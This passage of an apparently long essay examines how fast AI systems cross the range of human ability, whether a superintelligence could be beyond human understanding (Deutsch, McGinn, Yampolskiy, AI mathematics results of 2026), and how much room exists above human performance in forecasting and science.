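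Draughts is especially useful because programs reached perfect play in 2007, so the upper limit of skill is known. Programs took about 38 years to go from beginner level to better than any human, and only another 13 to reach perfect play.

Programs have not always taken decades to cross the human range. AI Impacts (2020) found that they took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a test of recognizing what is in a photograph. That range is probably narrow because everyone who takes the test has had a lifetime of practice at seeing.

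We also can't calculate a crossing time for many skills. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project inspired by AI Impacts, had this problem because developers sometimes test programs only against experts. Those tests show when a machine passed the best people but not when it passed the worst.

AI systems seem to have crossed the range of human ability faster since 2020. Leading models scored under 1 percent on Chollet's latest ARC games in March 2026, and by September one of them was beating the median person on nearly every level. However, the comparison is only with ordinary people, because these games have no champion comparable to Carlsen in chess.

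### Choosing experiments

AI research is a harder test, and the human competitors are experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results, which Jaffe and Sherburn treat as one part of "research taste". They built eight open-ended research tasks, which they keep secret so that models can't train on them. They also published a sample task that they didn't use, in which the goal is to select the best 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text for a small language model from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

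The model under test described each experiment to a second AI, which wrote all the code and was the same in every run. The model then read the report and decided what to try next. Each run could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with recent experience at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task under the same limits, without using AI to design experiments or interpret results, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that reaches the best expert's final score in 20 hours of computing instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2.

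GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03, so the best expert would have needed only about 3 percent of its computing time to match it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among the leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. At the newer pace, the leading models would go from a tenth of the best expert's efficiency to matching it in about ten months, compared with almost four years at the older pace.

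Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, regardless of how much computing each run used. By that measure, performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no significant change of pace. So even within one study, how fast machines are crossing the human range depends on the choice of scale, much as Salamon said.

TasteVal covers only a narrow part of research. Its tasks have clear scores and quick feedback, and the model doesn't choose the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The best experts measured how much results varied by chance before trusting an improvement, something Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely did.

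None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 72 percent combined known methods in a new way, and the rest tuned or modified existing ones.

Models seem to be further behind at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. The test treats human preferences as the right answers, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points when it correctly disagreed with them.

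TasteVal doesn't show how long models take to cross the full range of human ability, because no novices took part. We know roughly when models passed the best of the few experts tested on each task, but not when they passed a first-year student or whether they have passed the world's best researchers.

### Why years are a poor measure of distance

The time machines take to cross the range of human ability depends on how fast they are improving as well as how wide the range is. The speed of improvement varies with money, computing power and the number of people working on the problem.

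Vinding says that computers became about a million times more powerful while chess programs went from beating novices to beating Kasparov. A million is about 20 doublings. If computing power doubles every two years, 20 doublings take 40 years, close to the actual time. If a rich company doubled the computing power behind its chess program every six months, they would take only ten years. The human range would be just as wide in both cases. (Better software helped too, so computing power alone doesn't measure the distance either.)

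The record-setting engines ran on increasingly fast hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* lists the leading program on the Swedish computer rating list for each year. The 1984 leader had a rating of 1631 and ran on a 4-megahertz chip. In 2005, when Shredder 9 surpassed human level, it ran on a 1,200-megahertz chip. Clock speed had risen 300-fold, and newer chips also do more work per cycle.

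Money can also buy progress directly. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it cost 53 percent more and its multiplier rose by an estimated 38 percent, equal to about 1.4 months of progress at the recent pace. This gain is uncertain, but there is plenty of room to spend more, since an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. Jaffe and Sherburn also suspect AI companies haven't yet trained models specifically to choose experiments well. If companies start, models could improve faster.

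The time AI takes to cross the human range also depends on whether we count from when research begins or from when a particular program starts to learn. Programmers needed more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level at Go, but AlphaGo Zero, starting with only the rules, covered the same range in three days of training. They spent those decades finding a method that worked and waiting for computers fast enough to run it. Bostrom's quick final stretch describes those decades poorly, but it is a much better description of progress once the method and the computers were available.

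## Whether a superintelligence could be beyond human understanding

A machine could outperform the best humans at everything and still think in ways that people can follow. But according to the premise of Repetition, a mind far enough above us in intelligence would have thoughts that we could never grasp.

The physicist David Deutsch thinks no superintelligence could be beyond human understanding. His reason is universality, the claim that a mind able to reason in general symbols can in principle understand anything any other mind can.

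### Deutsch's argument for universality

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch responds to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, quotes the passage. We can set out the argument in five steps:

1. Some computers are universal, which means that each can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop comes close, apart from its limited memory.
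2. A person with a pencil and enough paper is universal too, because every computation breaks down into simple steps, such as reading a symbol and replacing it with another.
3. Thinking is a form of computation, so a person could carry out any train of thought that a superintelligence could have, though perhaps very slowly.
4. Any explanation that a mind can work out is something we could write down as a series of such steps.
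5. Only speed and memory separate us from a superintelligence, and technology can supply both, so no explanation is closed to us in kind.

Deutsch quotes Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Chollet similarly argued, in March 2026 posts that Smith quotes on Noahpinion, that machines have faster processing and perfect recall, but people can get most of the same benefits from external tools.

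Someone who sides with Rees could reply that we lack some special kind of thinking, which more speed and memory wouldn't give us. In the book, Deutsch answers that a part of reality only superhumans could explain would be no different from a realm of gods, so believing in it amounts to believing in the supernatural. In *David Deutsch*, a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he also argues that any special brain part would be a kind of computer, so we could build an artificial version and connect it to our brains. This second answer concedes a lot, because a person who needs a new brain part to understand an idea can't understand it now.

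In the same interview, Deutsch guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. If so, apes fail to understand quantum theory because of the program their brains run, even though the hardware is universal. A critic can then ask whether some better program might surpass ours as ours surpasses an ape's. Deutsch thinks not, because there is no higher level for a program that can already create explanations to reach. But he admits in the book that other levels of universality are conceivable, and only tentatively assumes there are none.

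Patel also asks about differences among people. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, which means they struggle with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driver's license, and he asks whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch says that, brain damage aside, they are held back by what they have learned and what they want. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel finds this hard to reconcile with studies of identical twins who grew up apart and still had similar IQs. Even if Deutsch is right, a person who could understand something in principle may never actually understand it.

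### Goldfish and star-sized computers

Vinge wrote that humans would understand posthumans about as well as goldfish understand us. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a 1998 collection, *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly about anything. A much stupider human would baffle them just as much, so the size of our lead has little to do with it. Hanson thinks understanding depends on whether a mind can handle abstract ideas at all and how much it knows about minds in general. He grants that the most capable new minds might require concepts that nobody has developed yet, but sees little reason to think those concepts couldn't be explained to us.

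In the mailing-list post *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) wrote that with enough people and enough time "we can compute and understand just about anything important". He acknowledged that the apparent generality of human language might have misled him into believing this.

The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes, applies the same idea to an extreme case, the Matrioshka brain, which is an imaginary computer that surrounds a star and uses all of its energy. Naam says we can already calculate how much computing it could do over the star's lifetime. We also know that two such brains couldn't exchange messages faster than light. If they surrounded the Sun and its nearest neighbor, a reply would take more than eight years. Game theory and evolutionary theory suggest that programs inside the brain would compete for its resources, and that some would form alliances or become parasites.

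Chimpanzees can't work out anything comparable about us, so our position does differ from theirs. But Naam's examples mostly concern limits on what a superintelligence could do. Someone who knows the rules of chess can list every move Magnus Carlsen is allowed to make without knowing which one he will choose or why.

### Carrying out steps without understanding them

Many critics think Deutsch's argument confuses carrying out a thought with understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook to write perfect replies to Chinese messages, without understanding a word. A participant in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* applies this to Einstein's pencil. If a person simulated a superintelligence on paper, any understanding would belong to the person and the paper together, and the person alone might have no idea what the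 simulated thoughts were about.

Deutsch (2019) doesn't think following steps is enough either. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations, which people do by guessing and then criticizing their guesses. But if thinking requires this, the universality of computers can't settle the question. We would need a separate reason to believe that human guesses can reach every explanation, and nobody has proved that they can.

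Time and memory also matter more than Deutsch's argument suggests. Suppose a superintelligence writes a proof with a trillion steps. A person who read one step per second without stopping would need about 32,000 years to finish it. A million people could divide the work and finish in 12 days, but each would have read only a millionth of the proof, and perhaps none of them could say why the theorem was true.

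People usually deal with long arguments by finding concepts that shorten them. The forum post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* gives the examples of treating a long series of chess moves as a "strategy" and a mass of traders as a "market". Each concept packs many details into one item, which we can then combine with others. The author concludes that human thought is universal and that our limits are only quantitative, but still expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous.

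Some truths seem to have no short explanation. Databases of perfect play for chess endings contain forced wins that take more than 500 moves, and strong players can't find a plan behind many of them. The computer found these wins without a plan, by working backward from every possible checkmate, so there may be no explanation beyond the list of moves.

A harder case would be an explanation too big for a human mind but not for a larger one. Cantlon and Piantadosi think a similar difference in capacity separates us from apes. A superintelligence might have an idea with 500 parts that make sense only together. We could write them all down but think about only a few at a time. Deutsch would be right if we could always break such an idea into smaller concepts, as we do with markets and strategies. Otherwise, a larger memory would make a superintelligence different from us in kind, because it could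 understand ideas that we never could.

### Questions that might be closed to us

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if the mind's ways of forming concepts can never lead to an understanding of it. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he argued that humans are cognitively closed to the explanation of consciousness. We know our experiences through introspection and our brains through observation, and he thinks neither could give us the concept that connects the two. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which our minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond our abilities. He compares us to rats, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires them to turn at every prime-numbered junction.

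These examples counter Deutsch's charge that Rees is appealing to the supernatural. Prime numbers aren't supernatural, though rats will never understand them, and McGinn thinks the link between brain and consciousness is just as natural. Deutsch can reply that rats, like goldfish, can't reason about abstract ideas, whereas people can deliberately extend their concepts, as mathematicians did when they introduced negative and imaginary numbers.

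Examples can't easily settle this dispute, because no human could name an idea that no human can have. If such ideas exist, we would notice only a question that stays confusing, and an ordinary unsolved problem looks the same.

In *Human ≠ AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can, and argues that humans fail this test. Even in 2020, programs could estimate what people look like from their voices, or tell from photographs of their retinas whether they smoke. He also borrows a thought experiment from Yann LeCun, in which someone cuts the million or so fibers of an optic nerve and reconnects them in random order. The scrambled signal contains the same information as before, but LeCun thinks that even a baby's brain could never learn to see well with it. A program that made no assumptions about which fibers were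 neighbors would not have this problem.

These are limits on what people can learn to do, more than on what they can understand. Nobody could learn to see through LeCun's scrambled optic nerve, but most people can understand why. Yampolskiy also judges humans mainly by what they can learn without computers. He begins with an imaginary AI that can't multiply 317 by 913. Most people can't do that in their heads either, but anyone who has learned long multiplication can do it on paper.

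For harder tasks, Yampolskiy suggests estimating how long a person would need to learn them, and counting a task as impossible for humans if 120 years wouldn't be enough. Deutsch could accept this, because he already allows for limits of time. But if we needed 120 years to learn one of a superintelligence's ideas, it might as well be beyond our understanding.

### Four kinds of understanding

In this debate, "understanding" another mind can mean predicting what it will do, following its reasoning, checking its results or grasping its aims. With chess engines, we can do some of these but not others.

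| Kind of understanding | How well people manage it with a chess engine |
|---|---|
| Predicting its moves | Poorly, although they can predict that it will win |
| Following its reasoning | In outline, or one line of play at a time |
| Checking its results | Easily once the game ends, but with difficulty for a single move |
| Grasping its aims | Completely |

No chess player can reliably predict the moves of an engine that is much better than they are. A player who could would be able to play the same moves and would be just as good. Beginners can't reliably predict the moves of club players either, so failing to predict a stronger mind shows only that it is stronger.

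People understand in general how chess engines work. As Deutsch explains, every position leads to a tree of possible continuations far too big to search completely. Since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, programmers have improved engines by focusing the search more narrowly on promising branches. But nobody reads through the search itself. If an engine examined ten million positions in a second, a person who spent a second on each would need almost four months. Commentators can still often explain a surprising move afterward by showing what would have happened if the engine had not played it.

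Urban's chimpanzee can't understand how people built the skyscraper or why they wanted one. Urban concludes that we can't know what a superintelligence will do, but that is a claim about prediction. A superintelligence could constantly surprise us with ideas that we understood once it explained them. For the gap between chimpanzees and humans to repeat between humans and a superintelligence, we would have to be unable to follow its reasoning even with its help.

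A chess program's aims are easy to understand only because programmers chose them. Deutsch expects a truly general AI to choose its own goals, and says nobody could prove what it will never think except by running it. Bostrom was more optimistic in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. He argued that because people will build the first superintelligence, they can influence its values and use them to predict what it will do, unless they make a serious mistake. He admitted that we might still be unable to imagine what living in the resulting world would be like, and that in that one sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

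### The AI mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test whether people can follow a machine's reasoning and check its results, because in 2026 AI systems solved several famous problems that people hadn't. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939.

The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials, which involve only addition, subtraction and multiplication. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains it by treating the numbers as coordinates of points in space. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether a rule flattens or folds the space around a point. According to the conjecture, if this quantity is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial rule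 can undo the first. Fable's rule meets the condition but sends three different points to the same place, so no rule can undo it.

Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives the whole rule in three lines. Anyone who can multiply fractions can check that it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). But Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, wrote that the construction looks like "a massive miracle". The determinant could have contained 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them vanish. Three polynomials of the same degree as the rule have only 120 coefficients each to adjust, or 360 in total.

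So mathematicians learned very little from checking the result. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who said that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing". Within days, however, someone found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it so that it relied on far fewer remarkable coincidences, though some remained.

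This case mostly supports Deutsch. It also shows that a long failure to solve a problem is poor evidence of cognitive closure. Well-known mathematicians had published faulty proofs of the conjecture, yet people could make sense of the answer almost as soon as they had it. According to Noahpinion, Tao used AI to help him understand the solution, which makes the case more ambiguous. Deutsch can count AI as a tool for thinking, like a better pencil, but a critic can point out that people may come to depend on machines to explain other machines' work.

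A long proof is a harder test than a counterexample. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of many true-or-false switches satisfies every condition on a list, where each condition involves up to three switches. It stated that the worst-case solving time must grow exponentially with the number of switches. On October 26, OpenAI published a refutation by one of its models, consisting of a faster method and a proof that it works.

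Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found the proof on October 16 and that OpenAI checked it the next day with Lean, a language for proofs that computers can verify. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time limit than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* says that an outside group would verify and explain the proof. Two of the group's leaders had helped to propose the hypothesis in 1999.

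A computer check can make people certain of a theorem long before they understand it. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how proof checkers let mathematicians split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and combine the solutions, confident that every piece is correct. No one on the team has to follow the whole proof. Someone still has to read the theorem's formal statement to make sure it matches what they meant, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

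A computer had checked OpenAI's proof before the outside experts had explained it, which slightly favors Deutsch's critics. But people also need time to absorb long proofs written by humans, so the delay alone doesn't suggest that this one is beyond human understanding.

An earlier result supports Deutsch more clearly. In May an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the result and wrote it up, and Will Sawin of Princeton then improved it, according to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*. Improving a result is better evidence of understanding than checking it, because it usually requires knowing which parts can be strengthened.

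These cases are weaker evidence about a much more advanced mind. Today's models learned mathematics from human writing, so they may use mostly human concepts, and a proof has to spell out its reasoning in a way that a business plan doesn't. Repetition would gain support if the best mathematicians, with AI help, studied a computer-checked proof for many years and still couldn't explain why it worked.

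### Where understanding lags

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) warns that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Their proofs may be correct and contain new ideas, but they are often messy and needlessly complicated. Cohn calls such proofs "math slop" and says that working through them can be exceptionally unpleasant. Mathematicians also get less credit for tidying up a discovery than for making one. Cohn regards an impenetrable solution as "barely progress at all", because the point of mathematics is understanding.

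Cohn's complaint is about bad explanations, which don't require a mind above ours. Human proofs often go through a messy stage too, and Cohn's own example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem about whole numbers, which other mathematicians haven't been able to understand fully. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid. If it is, a person can fail to get an idea across to nearly everyone else without being on a higher step of the staircase.

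The organizers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have changed their rules because of this lag. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. For the 2027 conference, the organizers limit each author to five submissions and require a 20-to-30-minute video for every paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say an author must give the talk personally, and reviewers may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

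This supports Deutsch's critics a little, because it shows that people can now produce a result without understanding it. But the organizers wouldn't ask authors to explain their proofs if they thought nobody could. They are dealing with authors who haven't made the effort to understand their proofs, which is different from a proof that nobody could understand even with effort.

The number of results may be a bigger problem than their difficulty. The public list for STOC 2027 has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as the conference received in each of the previous two years. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, according to Enter.co. If each needed nine people, as the Erdős result did, they would occupy about 6,500 mathematicians. Most of the manuscripts probably need far fewer, but OpenAI's mathematical advisory panel still recommended funding experts to analyze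 such results, UA.News reports. Even if Deutsch is right that people can understand any one of a machine's ideas, they could fall further behind every year because they don't have time to study them all.

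## How much room there is above human performance

The premise of Room is that a mind far better than ours is physically possible. Whether people could follow such a mind matters only if this premise is true. No accepted scale covers both people and machines, so the premise is easier to test one task at a time, by asking how far performance could exceed that of the best humans.

### The limits of a brain

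The case for a lot of room above human performance starts with the brain's physical limits. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the brain as "an extremely specific and limited organ". It has at most a quadrillion synapses (connections between neurons), runs on about 20 watts, tires after hours and wears out after decades. Using figures from Bostrom's book, Carlsmith calculates that computer chips switch about ten million times as fast as neurons can fire, and that light carries signals about a million times as fast as nerves do.

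Slow signals also limit how big a brain can usefully be. At 100 meters per second, a nerve signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimeters long. Light travels 450 kilometers in that time, so a signal could cross a machine hundreds of kilometers wide as quickly as it crosses a brain. Machines can also use far more power than brains do. A one-gigawatt data center draws as much as 50 million brains.

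The brain is probably also well short of the physical limit on computing per watt. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts could be enough for almost 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If all quadrillion synapses were active 200 times a second, far more often than in a real brain, there would be 2 × 10^17 events per second, and 20 watts would still be enough for more than 30,000 erasures per event.

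These figures show that a mind could be much faster and larger than ours, but not that it would think better. A switch on a chip does far less than a neuron, and a fast computer can run a bad program. Carlsmith also points to how much ability varies among people and among species, and to machines that already beat us at particular tasks.

### A rounder ball

Chollet accepts that machines will have more speed and memory than people, but he argues that intelligence itself has an optimum. In the March 2026 posts that Noahpinion quotes, he calls intelligence a "conversion ratio", which fits his definition of it as efficiency at turning experience into skill. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller.

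Geometers can measure an object's roundness by comparing its surface area with that of a perfect ball of the same volume. A cube scores 81 percent, a 20-sided die scores 94 percent, and nothing can score more than 100. Intelligence also has an optimum, in Chollet's view. He grants that smart people aren't quite there, but he suggests that they have little left to gain.

There does seem to be a limit to how much can be learned from a given set of data. Suppose we flip a nearly fair coin 100 times to estimate how often it lands heads. Without other information about the coin, the best estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Someone who forgot half of the flips would typically be off by about 7. A superintelligence that remembered all 100 could reduce the error to 5 points, but it would need more flips to do better.

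Smith had suggested something similar a year before Chollet's posts. He wrote that talking to Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to get lunch. Perhaps nobody can be much better at choosing lunch than thoughtful people are.

But a limit on how well a mind can learn from given data doesn't limit how much data it can take in, how much it can remember or how many possibilities it can search. A machine could watch a million coins at once. Some problems need more computing time but no more data. For example, a 600-digit number contains all the information needed to find its prime factors. Replying to Chollet in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a quantity like height, but calls the argument as a whole "mostly wrong".

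Chollet answers that people can get most of these advantages from tools. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. Yet they admit that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever it suggests. In such cases, the tool has most of the ability.

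Chollet's tests give some idea of how close people are to the optimum. In the ARC games, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as the median person, so the median person used at least twice as many as necessary. That gap is substantial, but a factor of two fits better with people being near the optimum than far below it. Astra also had far more training than the people did.

### Irreducible error

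Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can far surpass people at only a few real-world mental tasks, mostly those where speed matters, as it does in chess. In many others they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning prediction error that no reasoner can remove because the outcome is random or the needed data do not exist. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple tools.

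We can see how irreducible error works with the Brier score, a common measure of forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 percent, and a perfect forecaster says exactly that. The expected score is:

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

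For any other forecast *f*, the expected score is 0.21 + (*f* − 0.7)². Someone who says 60 or 80 percent can expect 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50 percent can expect 0.25. That is only 0.04 worse than the best possible expected score, so a superintelligence has very little room to do better.

However, the "true chance" depends on what information is available. Suppose that half of the events a forecaster puts at 70 percent really have a chance of 95 percent, and the other half 45 percent. The forecaster is right on average and scores 0.21. Someone who could tell the two groups apart would score:

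(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 2 = 0.1475

So almost a third of the error that looked irreducible would disappear. We can't tell from a forecaster's score alone how much of its error could be removed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a Brier score of 0.102 for xAI's Grok 4.20 in October 2025, compared with 0.117 for a leading model from a year earlier. A perfect forecaster would score 0.09, close to Grok's score, if every question had a true chance of 90 percent, but about 0.02, far below Grok's, if the true chances were all 98 percent.

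Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers have trouble testing this because they can't ask participants to risk much. In one study Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the tests cost people nothing or a small amount, such as a £20 bonus they gave to charity.

### Chaos

Chaos is one cause of irreducible error. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, so a small mistake about the present becomes a large one about the future. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day and a half:

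error after *t* days = initial error × 2^(*t*/1.5)

If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day and a half, it is about 1,000 times as large after 15 days. If that makes the forecast useless, a machine with instruments 1,000 times as accurate could forecast only 15 days further, and one with instruments a million times as accurate only 30 days further. In the real atmosphere, small disturbances grow faster than large ones, so the gain would be even smaller. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the limit for weather forecasts at about 15 days.

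Chaos limits prediction much more than it limits action. People with the materials can build a roof to keep out the rain, even though they can't know whether it will rain on a particular day next year.

### AI forecasters and the best humans

When Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction in April 2025, AI systems were clearly worse at forecasting than the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. Superforecasters are people with outstanding forecasting records, and ForecastBench is the institute's test for comparing them with AI. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, Cassi AI's system ranked above the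 superforecasters' median forecast.

The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the institute had to adjust for difficulty. Some of them had other complaints, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Many questions are about weather, sports or finance, where access to data may matter more than judgment. And because the institute tests several systems every two weeks, one of them will eventually get a good score by luck.

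Contests in which people and machines answer the same questions are more convincing. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which has hundreds of entrants, though the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

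The results so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because AI has caught up with trained people without clearly overtaking them. But the results would look the same if AI were passing the human level on its way up. If the two teams keep scoring about the same for several years while the models improve, the professionals are probably close to the limit on these questions.

Most people's forecasts are well short of the best possible accuracy. In a 2015 study described by the Hindustan Times, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Anyone who had tested only the ordinary forecasters might have mistaken much of their error for irreducible error.

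The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI company Preseen, thinks speed is AI's main advantage. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville writes that a model can spend half an hour on research that would take a person a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville doubts that the systems are near their ceiling, because some of their flaws, such as being unable to open certain web pages, look easy to fix. They may also have more room to improve on harder kinds of question. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), reports that experts still think AI is worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

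### Physics from a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could learn far more than we do from the same observations. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average person has an IQ of 140, and the stars start to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The message is a series of pictures of another universe, and people study each one for the ten years before the next arrives. By the third picture, they have worked out much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

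The theoretical limit on how much can be learned from data is high. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, so 20 bits could be enough to pick out one theory from a million. An uncompressed webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels contains over seven million bits.

Most of those bits contain no information about gravity. A physicist who blogs as titotal compares them to a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on. According to Newton, masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a meter apart, their mutual gravity moves each one about a billionth of a meter in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish could measure such a force in the 18th century only because he had a 160-kilogram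 ball and a sensitive balance in a sealed cage.

The frames also fit simpler theories: things could just accelerate downward, or the camera could be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires a huge mass outside the picture, the Earth. To show how little the pictures reveal, titotal used an apple and some grass that turned out to be computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

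If two theories predict the same observations equally well, the observations don't change the odds between them. Suppose a program for general relativity is 100 bits longer than one for a simpler theory in which things fall. Legg and Hutter's weighting of programs by simplicity, which Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner also uses, sets the initial odds against relativity at about 10^30 to 1. However intelligent the reasoner is, those odds stay the same until it sees something the simpler theory gets wrong.

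Yudkowsky can accept much of this, because he claims only that the machine would think of relativity, not that it would believe it. He also warns against assuming that a limit must be close to human ability, since a supernova's power is limited too, yet still far too great for a fireproof suit to protect anyone.

Demis Hassabis has proposed a more practical test: train an AI only on knowledge from before about 1911, and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he suggested this in February 2026, and Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he proposed it again later that year. The AI would have much more to work with than an apple, including Einstein's own first steps toward the theory.

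Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that today's language models would fail to find Einstein's theory. Einstein had too little data to find it by spotting patterns, and he couldn't deduce its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. He therefore had to jump to a new hypothesis, which Zahavy thinks language models can't do. The AI proofs of 2026 don't settle this, because those models mostly worked on questions people had already posed, using axioms people had already chosen.

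Researchers have started to build models with historical cutoffs, but it is hard to be sure that no later knowledge has leaked into their training. A single leaked account of general relativity could spoil Hassabis's test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests such models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A model that can describe events after its cutoff has probably seen later text. But if a model can't describe them, that is reassuring only when it reliably recalls earlier events.

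A machine that passed would only have matched Einstein, so an earlier cutoff would be a better test of Room. By 1870 people already knew about Riemann's geometry, Maxwell's equations for light and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. A machine that worked out general relativity from what was known then would have done something that took people another 45 years.

### What else a smarter mind needs

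In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task. He takes the idea from economics. For example, an air force with more pilots than planes gains little by hiring another pilot.

He lists five things that can hold back a smarter mind:

- The outside world is slow. Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
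- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, such as three bodies moving under each other's gravity.
- Laws, habits and governments are hard to change.
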